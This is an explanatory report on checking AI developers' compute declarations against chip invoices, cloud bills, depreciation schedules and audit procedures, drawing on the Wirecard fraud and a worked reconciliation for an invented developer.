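# Checking AI compute declarations against chip inventories, cloud invoices and company accounts

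## Compute declarations and the records that could test them

A compute declaration is a developer's statement of how much computation it used, for which training runs, over a stated period. Training a large AI model uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, that the chips perform. Some laws already require developers to give such figures to a regulator. Researchers who want to slow the development of AI have proposed fuller declarations that cover everything a company does with its chips.

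An inspector can ask for evidence about any training run a developer lists, but a run left off the list is harder to find. A promise not to train is the extreme case, since it amounts to an empty list. In both cases, verification requires showing that no run is missing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for monitoring training chips in which an owner shows that a forbidden run did not happen partly by proving which other runs did. That works only if the inspector knows how many chips the owner has, so under the proposal chip-producing countries would also track every chip to stop owners from understating their total.

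The check subtracts the GPU-hours that declared uses account for from the GPU-hours that were available. A GPU-hour is one AI chip available or in use for one hour, and the difference is called the residual. If both figures are accurate, any hidden run must fit within the residual. Ordinary business records could supply the figure for available GPU-hours. Companies buy chips, borrow against them, write down their value and pay rent on them, and they record all of this for reasons unrelated to AI rules.

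### Anthropic's pretraining delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay arguing for slower AI development. He announced that the company was delaying the pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the purpose was to improve security and alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if progress on safety falls short by January.

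StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage about the pause on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a reader there asked how outsiders would know whether the pause was real. The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another reader replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a sham pause.

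Business records alone would not show whether Anthropic kept its word to delay pretraining, because its chips stayed in use for other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, pointed out that this research continues, and estimated that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. December's cloud bill could look much the same either way. Published accounts have a similar weakness. Anthropic's stock-market filing, as described by Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, splits an $8.9 billion compute bill for half a year into research and development, which took most of it, and serving customers, which took less than a third. Pretraining and the other research would both count as research and development.

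An outsider would need the research hours broken down by run, and assurance that the breakdown covers every chip. Three weeks before the announcement, Lifland (2026) proposed something close to this in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Companies would regularly report how they use their compute, and third-party auditors would verify the reports. The auditors would have to establish that the compute they can see is used as the company claims, and that the company has no compute they can't see. Lifland's best guess is that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development needs a verified chip inventory, including proposals that only require safeguards, because a company could switch the safeguards off on unmonitored chips.

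### What the law asks for, and why it counts operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and could pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must supply the information that demonstrates this. Providers of smaller general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the computation used, the training time and the energy consumed, and produce the relevant parts on request. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes these duties. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency for frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations.

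Both laws impose duties for individual models, and neither requires a developer to account for all its chips. A developer could therefore report fully and honestly on one model without disclosing how it used its other chips. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, came closer to making companies declare their capacity. It required them to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

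Lawmakers chose operations as the unit partly because a developer can estimate them before training starts, and partly because more computation has generally meant a more capable model. A cloud company could also check the count without seeing the developer's secrets. A threshold in dollars, the obvious alternative, would need constant adjustment because computation gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, and there is no agreed rule on whether the total should include salaries or experiments. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the EU line at about $7 million of training cost. The researcher Sara Hooker has objected that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, but they defend the threshold for the narrower purpose of picking out the ten to twenty most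 advanced models.

For an auditor the choice of unit has an awkward side: invoices and cloud bills do not come in FLOP. They come in chips, hours and dollars, and a formula has to bridge the gap:

**FLOP used = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak speed (FLOP per second) × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that the workload achieves. Suppose a developer runs 8,000 H100s for 30 days, or 5.76 million GPU-hours. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A utilisation of 50% is a fair assumption, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes it as already common in training. At that rate, the run uses 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU line. At 40% utilisation, the same chips would perform 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP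 in the same time and stay under it. Reaching California's line in a month at 50% would take about 77,000 chips.

Outside records can supply the number of chips and often the hours. The chip's model gives the peak speed, but this varies with numerical precision. An H100, for example, works about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Only the developer's own logs show utilisation, so an auditor without them has to assume a figure. The result is an upper bound on the size of the run, as Erben and colleagues note of cloud data.

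### Under-reported runs and missing runs

Erben and colleagues distinguish two faults in a declaration. A developer may under-report a run's compute so that the model seems to fall below a threshold, or leave the run out entirely and avoid every duty that comes with it.

If a developer reports a training run but understates its compute, a regulator can compare the result of the hardware formula with a second estimate, based on the size of the model and the amount of training data, and perhaps with a third inferred from energy use. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates by the two main methods can differ by a factor of two, so if the gap were between twofold and tenfold, the regulator could do little more than ask for a fuller explanation. A more serious weakness is that the developer supplies all the inputs, so false figures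 that agree with one another would pass.

An undeclared run has no reported figures to compare, so the search has to start from the chips. Baker and colleagues identify two possible sources of computation for such a run. The developer may make undeclared use of a declared cluster, or it may have a cluster that it never declared, either standing alone or hidden inside a known data centre. If the cluster is declared, both sides agree that the chips exist and the dispute is over how their hours were used. Before anyone can examine the use of a hidden cluster, they have to find it by looking for traces of purchases, leases and loans.

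Strong evidence on one source of compute does not make up for weak evidence on the other, because a developer set on cheating will choose whichever gives the smaller chance of discovery. Baker and colleagues therefore rate a whole verification scheme by its weakest part. A developer could also take some computing time from each source, keeping both amounts small enough to escape notice. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues propose lowering the threshold for each check, for instance to half the size of the run that the rules aim to catch.

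The account is based on chips rather than on the electricity, data or code that a training run also uses. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little physical space that they are hard to count and easy to hide. Large-scale training uses thousands of chips, and Baker and colleagues judge that inspectors can account for them less intrusively than for the other ingredients. The chip-hour is also the industry's standard billing unit, so commercial records already use it.

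Chip counts measure computing capacity but not its purpose because, as Shavit observes, training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a beneficial one. Shavit also warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of training chips had already gone out to buyers, and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. A chip count cannot detect training runs small enough to fit on the chips it misses.

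### The records

Six kinds of business record bear most directly on how many chips a developer had and for how long.

| Record | Who keeps it, and why | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip invoice | The seller, to collect payment and book revenue; the buyer, to support its accounts | Chip model, quantity, price, date, usually a delivery address | Whether anyone switched the chips on, or where they went after a resale |
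| Asset register | The owner of the chips, to keep track of equipment for accounts, tax and insurance | Equipment owned, its location, when it entered service and when it left | Rented chips, and anything the owner chose not to enter |
| Depreciation schedule | The owner's finance staff, to spread the cost over the equipment's useful life | Cost and start date of each class of equipment, as a cross-check on the register | Chip counts, where one line covers servers, cables and cooling; use after the book value reaches zero |
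| Cloud bill | The cloud company, to charge for its service; the customer, to check the charge | GPU-hours by chip type and period, sometimes how the chips were connected | What the chips computed; hours bought from another supplier |
| Reserved-capacity contract | Both parties, to fix price and supply in advance | How many chips the customer must pay for, and over what dates | Whether the customer used them |
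| Lender's collateral list | The lender, to know what it can seize if the borrower defaults | Particular equipment at particular sites, in some cases by serial number | Chips that secure no loan |

The asset register and the depreciation schedule are internal documents of the chips' owner. If the developer owns the chips, the same people who leave a cluster out of the declaration can leave it out of the register. Another party also holds a copy of each of the other four records, and a seller or lender could lose money if the count is wrong. These records are useful as a test because of this independence, which is weaker where the two parties are connected. Erben and colleagues make this point about cloud companies that are closely integrated with a developer or belong to the same group.

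Cloud companies hold the most informative records of the six. To bill customers and monitor performance, they already collect data on the type and size of each customer's workloads. If one customer holds tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for long enough, that is evidence of a large training run, even if nobody looks at the code. A developer can weaken this evidence by splitting a run across several suppliers. Each bill then shows only part of the run, so the auditor needs all of them.

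Records kept only in money are much less precise. A run at the EU threshold would cost an estimated $7 million, less than a thousandth of Anthropic's $8.9 billion half-year compute bill. A run at California's threshold would cost ten times as much, which is still under 1% of that bill. An omission of that size could be hidden in a discrepancy that a financial auditor would see no reason to pursue, so records that count chips or hours matter more here than dollar totals.

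Auditors call the two claims at stake completeness, meaning that the books leave out nothing that belongs in them, and existence, meaning that what the books contain is real. Baker and colleagues use completeness in the same sense for compute, to mean that there are no undeclared large clusters and no undeclared large-scale uses of the declared ones. Testing for completeness means starting from evidence outside the declaration and looking for the matching entry.

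It also matters whether the declared uses of compute were real, because a developer can account for every chip and still hide a run by overstating something else. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sketches what a full declaration might look like, with every workload logged in GPU-hours and different chips converted into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. In its example, 64% of the hours go to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers and 7% to idle time, which covers spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. On a fleet of 100,000 H100s, 7% of a year is about 61 million GPU-hours, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP at 50% utilisation. If the developer invented the idle time, checking the declaration against a complete chip inventory would still leave no hours unaccounted for. A reserved-capacity contract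 would not expose the invention either, because the customer pays the same for a chip whether it is idle or busy.

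## How auditors look for what was left out of the books

A company can leave debts out of its accounts to look healthier than it is. To find what is missing, auditors test completeness by starting from invoices and delivery notes and looking for the matching entries in the ledger, the company's running record of its transactions. To test existence, they work in the other direction, from a ledger entry to the document behind it, because an invented entry has no genuine document.

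Suppose a company received 100 invoices in December but entered only 97 in its ledger. An auditor who checks each entry against its invoice will find nothing wrong. To find the three that were left out, the auditor has to start from the 100 invoices and look for each one in the ledger.

Training runs pose the same problem. If a developer carried out 13 runs and declared only 12, even the strictest check of those 12 will not reveal the thirteenth. To find it, the inspector has to start from other evidence of the run, such as a cloud bill, and check whether it matches a declared run.

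Completeness tests cannot expose a hidden run that the developer has declared as idle time. Catching one requires an existence test, in which the auditor picks some of the declared idle hours and looks for evidence, such as power readings, that the chips were idle.

### The search for unrecorded liabilities

Auditors look for missing debts with a routine called the search for unrecorded liabilities. McGraw Hill's textbook chapter *Auditing the Purchasing Process* sets out the main steps, and each has a counterpart for compute. The auditor first asks managers how they make sure that late bills are recorded before the accounts close. A compute auditor would ask who can open a cloud account or order servers, and how the resulting hours get into the declaration. The answers prove little, but they show where an item could be left out.

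The auditor then turns to payments made after the period ended. A company can keep a December debt out of its December accounts, but the supplier will eventually want to be paid. The auditor takes the large payments from the first weeks of the new year, finds the invoice or delivery record for each, and checks the date. If the goods arrived in December, the debt belonged in the old year's accounts. For compute, the auditor would take large payments to cloud companies, chip sellers, data-centre landlords and power suppliers, read the service dates on the invoices, and look for the matching hours in the declaration. This step misses compute that was paid for in advance. A developer that paid in March for chips it used in December makes no payment for them in January, so the auditor has to check earlier payments as well.

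Warehouse staff record goods on arrival, often weeks before the invoice comes. Auditors check delivery notes not yet matched to an invoice, since each may represent a debt missing from the accounts. In a compute audit, the equivalent would be a delivery note for a rack of servers missing from the chip inventory. Warehouse and finance staff usually keep separate records, so anyone hiding a cluster has to alter both.

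Many suppliers also send their customers a monthly statement of invoices and payments, which auditors compare with the company's own account for that supplier. Compute auditors could use a cloud company's report of GPU-hours, broken down by account and type of chip, in the same way. McGraw Hill adds that auditors may write to suppliers to which the company appears to owe little or nothing. An unrecorded debt makes the recorded balance too small, so the worst omissions may be in accounts that show little or no debt. For the same reason, a compute auditor would write to cloud companies that the developer says it hardly uses or has left.

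Open purchase orders are orders for which the company has recorded no delivery. An order alone does not create a debt in the accounts, but the goods may have arrived unrecorded. The compute auditor would list chip orders past their delivery date and reserved-capacity contracts whose start date has passed with no hours declared. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a late delivery, which the supplier can confirm.

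Finally, auditors test cut-off, which is whether the company recorded each item in the right period. They check deliveries and invoices from the days on either side of the year end. Training runs last for weeks, so some will continue past a reporting date. A run on 10,000 H100s from 12 December to 20 January uses 4.8 million GPU-hours in each year. At 50% utilisation, each half comes to about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the whole run is well over it. A developer that declared the halves as separate runs would appear to have stayed under the threshold. It could also leave the run out of both declarations by assigning it to the other year each time. To prevent this, the auditor would follow any run in progress on 31 December through to its end.

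Most of these steps start from documents the company holds, and someone who can leave an entry out of the ledger can often remove the document too. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that fraud examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Offenders deleted or withheld electronic documents in 17% of the cases, deleted or omitted transactions in the accounting system in 12%, and forced or altered account reconciliations in 7%. They created false paper documents in 39%. Auditors therefore also question people outside the company.

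### Confirmations, counts and related parties

A confirmation is a written reply that an auditor gets directly from a third party about a balance or a contract. The current American rules are in *AS 2310* (2023), a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The revised standard applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

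Under AS 2310, auditors choose which items to confirm, send the requests directly to the outside party and receive the replies directly. If a reply goes to the company instead, the auditor has to ask the sender for it again. Auditors must watch for signs that someone has intercepted or altered a reply, such as an unfamiliar return address, and must consider whether the person replying has a reason to mislead them. They may send and receive messages through an electronic service, but not if the company could override its controls.

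The new standard's main addition is that auditors must confirm cash held by third parties or look directly at the third parties' records. The older standard required confirmation only for money that customers owed, but Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB modernizes audit standard for confirmation* notes that most auditors already confirmed cash too.

Auditors can use confirmations to test completeness as well as existence, but the wording of the request affects how reliable the evidence is. A negative request asks the outside party to reply only if it disagrees with the stated figure. The PCAOB treats silence as much weaker evidence than a reply and does not let auditors rely on negative requests alone. A blank form asks the outside party to fill in the figure itself, which may give more reliable evidence, but fewer parties reply because it takes more work.

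The blank form is also better for finding hidden compute. If an auditor asks a cloud company to confirm that a developer used 3 million GPU-hours, the company may truthfully agree about one account and not mention a second. With a blank form, the auditor could ask for every account, contract and GPU-hour that the company supplied to the developer or to anyone acting for it. The PCAOB also suggests that auditors consider asking banks about other dealings with the company being audited, such as credit lines and guarantees, and asking about any suspected side agreements. An unwritten promise of extra chips would be one such agreement.

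The international standard on confirmations, ISA 505, likewise calls for a direct written reply and for the auditor to control the exchange, but the international rules leave auditors more freedom over when to request a confirmation.

Under the PCAOB's AS 2510 and the international ISA 501, auditors should also attend when a company counts a significant inventory. ISA 501 describes test counts from the count sheet to the shelf and from the shelf to the count sheet. Starting from the shelf tests whether the count sheet is complete. In a data centre, the auditor would choose racks on the floor and look up their serial numbers in the declared inventory. However, the attendance rules in both standards cover only inventory, and a developer's chips are normally long-term equipment. A count also covers only the sites that the auditor knows about.

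Audit procedures for related parties can help find other sites. Under the PCAOB's AS 2410, auditors must test whether a company has identified all the people and companies connected to it, taking into account what they learn elsewhere in the audit. Under the international standard ISA 550, they must also stay alert for connections that managers have not disclosed. In a compute audit, an affiliate might hold chips of its own or be the supplier whose confirmation the auditor planned to rely on.

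### Wirecard's confirmations

Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX 30, the country's main share index. It claimed that its outsourced operations in Asia had generated large sums of cash, and that a trustee held this cash in escrow accounts. According to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), Wirecard announced on 22 June 2020 that €1.9 billion of this money was missing. The company collapsed within days. The accounting firm EY had audited it for about a decade.

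In February 2016, EY wrote to Citadelle Corporate Services, a Singapore firm acting as the trustee, and asked what it had held for Wirecard at the end of 2015. R. Shanmugaratnam, a Citadelle director, replied in late March that it had held nothing. He was telling the truth, apparently by accident, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). EY asked Wirecard to clarify, and Wirecard's head of accounting answered that the reply covered only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that EY would surely receive a second confirmation.

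It came the same day. Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, had supplied the wording, according to court documents described in Alkhatib's *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (2026). Shanmugaratnam put it on Citadelle's letterhead and sent EY three letters confirming the balances. He issued 13 false letters between March 2016 and April 2018, covering more than €1.1 billion, according to Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in January 2026, and he said he would appeal. Oliver Bellenhaus, a Wirecard manager who is a defendant and the chief witness in the Munich trial, testified that he later forged bank statements for Citadelle to pass on to EY. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports that the Munich court is due to rule on 14 January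 on the former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two co-defendants.

EY thus had letters from a third party, the trustee, but Wirecard said the money was in accounts at OCBC, a Singapore bank. From 2016 to 2018 EY did not check with OCBC and relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. EY argued that Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee. A senior auditor at a rival firm, quoted by Fortune (2020), called confirming bank balances "day-one training".

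If OCBC had answered directly, it could not have confirmed the balances, because Citadelle never held the money. Events in 2020 suggest what the bank would have said. By then Wirecard had a new trustee and said the cash was at two other Asian banks. According to a Wirecard statement carried by The Edge Singapore, both banks replied that they could not assign the account numbers.

EY sent its 2016 request to an outside party, as AS 2310 now requires for cash, but that party wanted to keep its business relationship with Wirecard's executives. When its honest first reply contradicted the books, EY asked Wirecard to explain, and Wirecard arranged for a more favourable letter. A developer that rents chips through a reseller could get a similar letter from the reseller. The auditor would do better to ask the data centre's operator, whose position is closer to the bank's.

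A hidden cluster would be harder to find than Wirecard's missing cash. Wirecard listed money that did not exist, so its auditor, EY, had a bank's name and could have settled the matter with one question to that bank. A developer hiding a cluster does not declare it, so the auditor does not know which operator to ask and has to write to every company that could have supplied the chips.

### How often concealment comes to light

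External auditors discover few of the frauds that fraud examiners investigate. In the ACFE's 2026 survey, tips exposed 43% of the cases, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. Account reconciliation, in which staff compare one set of records with another, exposed 5%, and external audit 2%. The frauds that reconciliation exposed had typically lasted eight months, against 18 months for those that external auditors found.

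These percentages describe how known frauds were discovered, so they do not mean that auditors miss 98% of what they examine. In many cases a tip may have come first. The median loss was only $104,000, which the auditor of a large company would have little reason to pursue. In 90% of the cases somebody stole or misused the employer's assets, whereas a developer that hides a training run is acting for itself. Financial statement fraud is a closer parallel, and it made up 6% of the cases and lasted a median of two years.

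The share of tips gives some support to the LessWrong reader who expected somebody to blow the whistle on a sham pause. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. A large training run needs engineers, chips and electricity, so people inside and outside the company would probably know something about it. To report it, they would also have to know that it was missing from the declaration, which is a reason to let staff see what their employer has declared.

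The ACFE can count only frauds that somebody found. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds go undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, including the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors. Those auditors, along with journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls), had strong reasons to look for further frauds among these companies, while other companies faced something closer to normal scrutiny.

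Dyck and colleagues made two assumptions: that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. It follows that:

**Share of frauds caught in normal times = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients**

The sample consisted of 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, each with more than $750 million in assets. The researchers counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. One measure was restatements, which are corrections to a company's published accounts, excluding those for clerical errors. Based on the published totals, there were about 51 restatements among the Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 among the others (4.9%). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.34. For frauds that auditors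 exposed, the ratio was 0.29, but this is based on only about seven cases at Andersen clients and 14 elsewhere.

Dyck and colleagues combined these two measures to estimate that one-third of frauds are caught in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They also estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Most of the cases are allegations that companies settled out of court, so no judge established intent.

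Eight measures of misconduct for 1998 to 2000 gave no sign that Andersen's clients were worse than other companies, and by 2004 to 2006 the two groups no longer differed significantly. The second assumption is less secure because the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds, which would mean that even fewer than a third come to light in normal times. However, most of the evidence predates the full effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened American auditing and created the PCAOB. Audits may have improved since then, so they may now catch a larger share of frauds.

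This evidence fits the case of a hidden training run better than the ACFE's does, because it concerns large companies that misled outsiders. Although these companies had annual audits, ordinary scrutiny seems to have missed about two-thirds of the misconduct. Closer scrutiny exposed roughly three times as much, so anyone with enough reason to look could have found much of the evidence. An auditor who treats a compute declaration as a yearly formality should expect a detection rate nearer that of ordinary scrutiny.

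### What an audit opinion covers

A developer might offer its audited accounts as evidence that nothing is missing. Under the general standard in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the financial statements as a whole present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting rules it follows. The auditor must obtain reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB describes as high but not absolute.

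The auditor's opinion does not cover GPU-hours. The accounts show chips that the developer owns at cost less depreciation, and include rented chips in an expense. A developer can hide a run without falsifying either amount. For example, it could record and pay its cloud bill in full but use some of the hours for an undeclared run. Its compute declaration would be false, but its accounts would be correct, so an auditor who found the run would have no figure in them to change.

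A cluster bought off the books makes the accounts wrong, so the auditor has a reason to look for it, but only if the error is material, meaning large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts. For the biggest developers, the cost of a run at the legal thresholds is probably too small to be material, so an auditor could overlook it and still give a sound opinion.

Checking GPU-hours would take a separate engagement. Accountants already do such work for other non-financial figures, including greenhouse gas emissions. For compute, the parties would have to agree whether a GPU-hour means an hour available or an hour in use, and which affiliates the declaration covers. They would also have to set materiality in GPU-hours instead of dollars. If the rules aim to catch a training run at the EU's threshold, the auditor has to pursue any unexplained difference large enough to include such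 a run, and smaller differences too, even if those hours cost little.

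## A worked reconciliation and the smallest hidden run it could reveal

Whether an unexplained difference could hide a training run depends on the size of the fleet and how closely the records agree. This example covers one calendar year at Marlow, an invented developer. On 1 January Marlow owned 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It put another 40,000 into service on 1 July and rented 50,000 for the whole year. The full year has 8,760 hours, and the half-year from 1 July has 4,416.

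| Marlow's year (all figures invented) | GPU-hours, millions |
|---|---|
| 60,000 owned chips, full year | 525.6 |
| 40,000 owned chips, from 1 July | 176.6 |
| 50,000 rented chips, full year | 438.0 |
| **Available** | **1,140.2** |
| Named pretraining runs | 210.0 |
| Later training stages | 130.0 |
| Experiments | 290.0 |
| Serving customers | 310.0 |
| Idle time | 75.0 |
| Repairs | 45.0 |
| **Explained** | **1,060.0** |
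| **Residual** | **80.2** |

To see what Marlow could have done with the residual, the auditor converts it into operations. The H100's 16-bit peak is 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, half the 8-bit figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At 40% utilisation:

**80 million × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP**

At this rate, a run at California's threshold of 10^26 needs about 70 million GPU-hours, and one at the EU's threshold of 10^25 needs about 7 million. Marlow could therefore have fitted one 10^26 run or eleven 10^25 runs into its unexplained hours.

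The answer depends on the assumed utilisation. Below 35%, the same hours would be too few for a run at California's threshold. At the 50% that Baker and colleagues call common, they would yield 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and a run in 8-bit arithmetic could reach twice that. An auditor who wants a safe upper bound should assume 8-bit arithmetic, because the developer chooses the format and has no reason to choose a slower one.

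### The record behind each line

The seller's invoices show how many chips Marlow bought. At eight chips per server, the July expansion should consist of 5,000 servers. Each has a serial number, and the auditor can ask the seller for a list of the serial numbers it shipped. Comparing that list with the servers in the racks would reveal any that went to another site. Serial numbers also prevent double counting when the seller replaces a broken server, since the invoices then cover two servers but Marlow has only one that works.

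Marlow's asset register gives the date each server entered service. If the 40,000 new chips were running by 1 June but the register says 1 July, the sum leaves out 28.8 million GPU-hours, enough for four runs at the EU's threshold. The seller's invoices can't establish the date, because chips may sit unused for a long time until buildings and power are ready. Epoch AI assumes that a chip is first used between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia sells it. The data centre's power readings would give a better date.

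An error in the other direction can make an honest developer look suspicious. If the 40,000 chips came into service in batches, two weeks late on average, Marlow had 13.4 million fewer GPU-hours than the table shows. The residual then falls to 66.8 million GPU-hours, or 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just under California's threshold. An auditor would make corrections like this before treating any of the residual as suspicious.

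The main record for the rented chips is the cloud bill. Cloud companies have long used their own billing formats, which makes bills from different companies hard to combine. FOCUS's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (2026) is an open standard that gives these bills common column names. (FinOps means managing cloud spending.) A bill in this format can break charges down by account, sub-account, region and resource, with the quantity used and its unit. A reseller's bill can also name the company that hosts the machines. An auditor could then write to that host directly, a step that EY skipped with the bank in the Wirecard case.

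The standard also has a column relevant to idle time. FOCUS's *Capacity Reservation Status* requires every usage charge against a customer's reserved capacity to be labelled either "Used", for the part the customer drew on, or "Unused", for the rest. An earlier version always required the "Unused" label but required the "Used" label only where the cloud company supported it.

Unlike a reservation contract, a bill with these labels might expose invented idle time. Suppose Marlow attributes 30 million of its 75 million idle hours to the rented chips. If the bill lists 28 million unused hours on those chips, the two records roughly agree. If it lists only 5 million, Marlow had servers running for 25 million hours that it calls idle, which is enough for about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The auditor can use the mismatch to decide which hours to ask about and where to look for power readings, but it doesn't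 prove that Marlow trained anything, because an engineer can start a server and leave it waiting for work.

*Introducing FOCUS 1.4* (Alpay and Cowsert, 2026) describes changes that make the bills easier to audit. Version 1.4, which the standard's steering committee ratified in June 2026, adds a dataset of invoice lines so that a customer can match usage records to the invoice it paid. It expands the dataset on contract commitments from 13 columns to 30, including the payment schedule and whether the customer committed to an amount of use or of spending. It also sets rules for how corrections appear. In FOCUS, "completeness" means that the data contain every column the customer needs, which differs from the auditor's sense of the word. An export that fully meets the standard can still omit a second billing account that the customer didn't mention.

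Adoption is voluntary, and a supplier may provide only some of the fields. Nebius' *FOCUS fields*, for example, lists the standard columns the AI cloud company currently exports. If a bill has no usable quantities, the auditor can use the capacity contract instead.

Large contracts usually set a minimum purchase. Customers of the cloud company CoreWeave generally sign take-or-pay contracts lasting several years, which oblige them to pay for a stated amount of capacity whether or not they use the chips. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, its committed contracts had an average length of about five years at the end of 2025, and it had $60.7 billion of contracted work still to deliver, up from $15.1 billion a year before. Such a contract for 50,000 chips would support Marlow's 438 million rented hours.

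However, it would support them only as a minimum. CoreWeave also sells capacity by the hour without a commitment, so a customer can use more than its contract requires, and only the bills will show the extra. If the contract states its minimum only in dollars, the auditor also has to guess the price. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, Marlow's minimum payment would be $876 million. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic effectively paid between $1.50 and $2.50 an hour in 2024 for capacity equal to one H100. At those prices, $876 million would buy between 350 million and 584 million hours, a difference large enough for three runs at California's threshold.

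Companies' published commitments are even vaguer. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) gives a single figure of $237.67 billion for non-cancellable commitments covering cloud capacity, servers, data centres and consumer hardware.

### Testing the chip count by depreciation

Depreciation gives a second estimate of how many chips Marlow owned. Under the usual straight-line method, the charge is the same every year:

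**Annual charge = number of chips × cost per chip ÷ useful life in years**

Suppose each of Marlow's chips cost $40,000, including its share of the server. The 40,000 chips that arrived in July count for half a year, so Marlow depreciates the equivalent of 80,000 chips for the full year. The charge for that year is $533 million if Marlow depreciates the chips over six years, and $640 million if it depreciates them over five.

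An outsider who sees a charge of $640 million and assumes a six-year life will calculate that Marlow had the equivalent of 96,000 chips, 16,000 more than it declared. Over a year, 16,000 chips could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If Marlow did use a six-year life and had hidden 16,000 chips, its charge would be the same $640 million, so the outsider can't tell from the total alone whether Marlow has a hidden cluster or a different accounting policy.

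Useful lives vary between companies and over time. Microsoft (2026) depreciates servers and network equipment over two to six years. Amazon lengthened the life of its servers from five years to six in January 2024, then cut it back to five for some of them a year later. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the cut to faster technical change, particularly in AI. Meta instead raised the life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years in January 2025, according to the filing quoted by Hudson Labs. Calcalist reports that Meta has since given some non-AI servers a life of seven years.

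These changes greatly affect the depreciation charge. Amazon's added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation. If each chip costs $40,000 and is depreciated over six years, an outsider who overlooked the change would mistake the increase for 210,000 additional chips. Meta's change reduced its depreciation by $2.92 billion over the year, according to figures compiled by Hudson Labs. On the same assumptions, the outsider would undercount Meta's chips by more than 400,000.

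The accounting life also doesn't show how long a chip keeps working. The big cloud companies depreciate their AI hardware over five or six years, and Fortune (2026) reports criticism from people who expect it to lose its value sooner. If Marlow adopted a three-year life, its depreciation charge would double to $1.07 billion with no change in the chips. Three years later the charge on those chips would fall to zero, though they might still be running.

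The original cost of the equipment avoids some of this trouble because it doesn't depend on the useful life. At the end of the year, Marlow's books should list its 100,000 chips at $4 billion before depreciation, and that figure should stay the same until Marlow sells or scraps them, even once they are fully depreciated. The auditor still has to know the price, and public accounts rarely separate chips from other equipment. Microsoft reports one total for servers, network equipment and software, which was $215.9 billion in June 2026. A 1% error in that total would equal the cost of 54,000 chips at Marlow's price.

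With access to the books, the auditor would know the price, starting date and useful life of each batch and could calculate the expected depreciation charge exactly. If Marlow's policy specified six years and the charge came to $640 million, the extra $107 million would need an explanation. This test can help reveal chips that a developer recorded in its accounts but left out of the inventory it gave the inspector, but not chips it omitted from both. It also doesn't cover the 50,000 rented chips.

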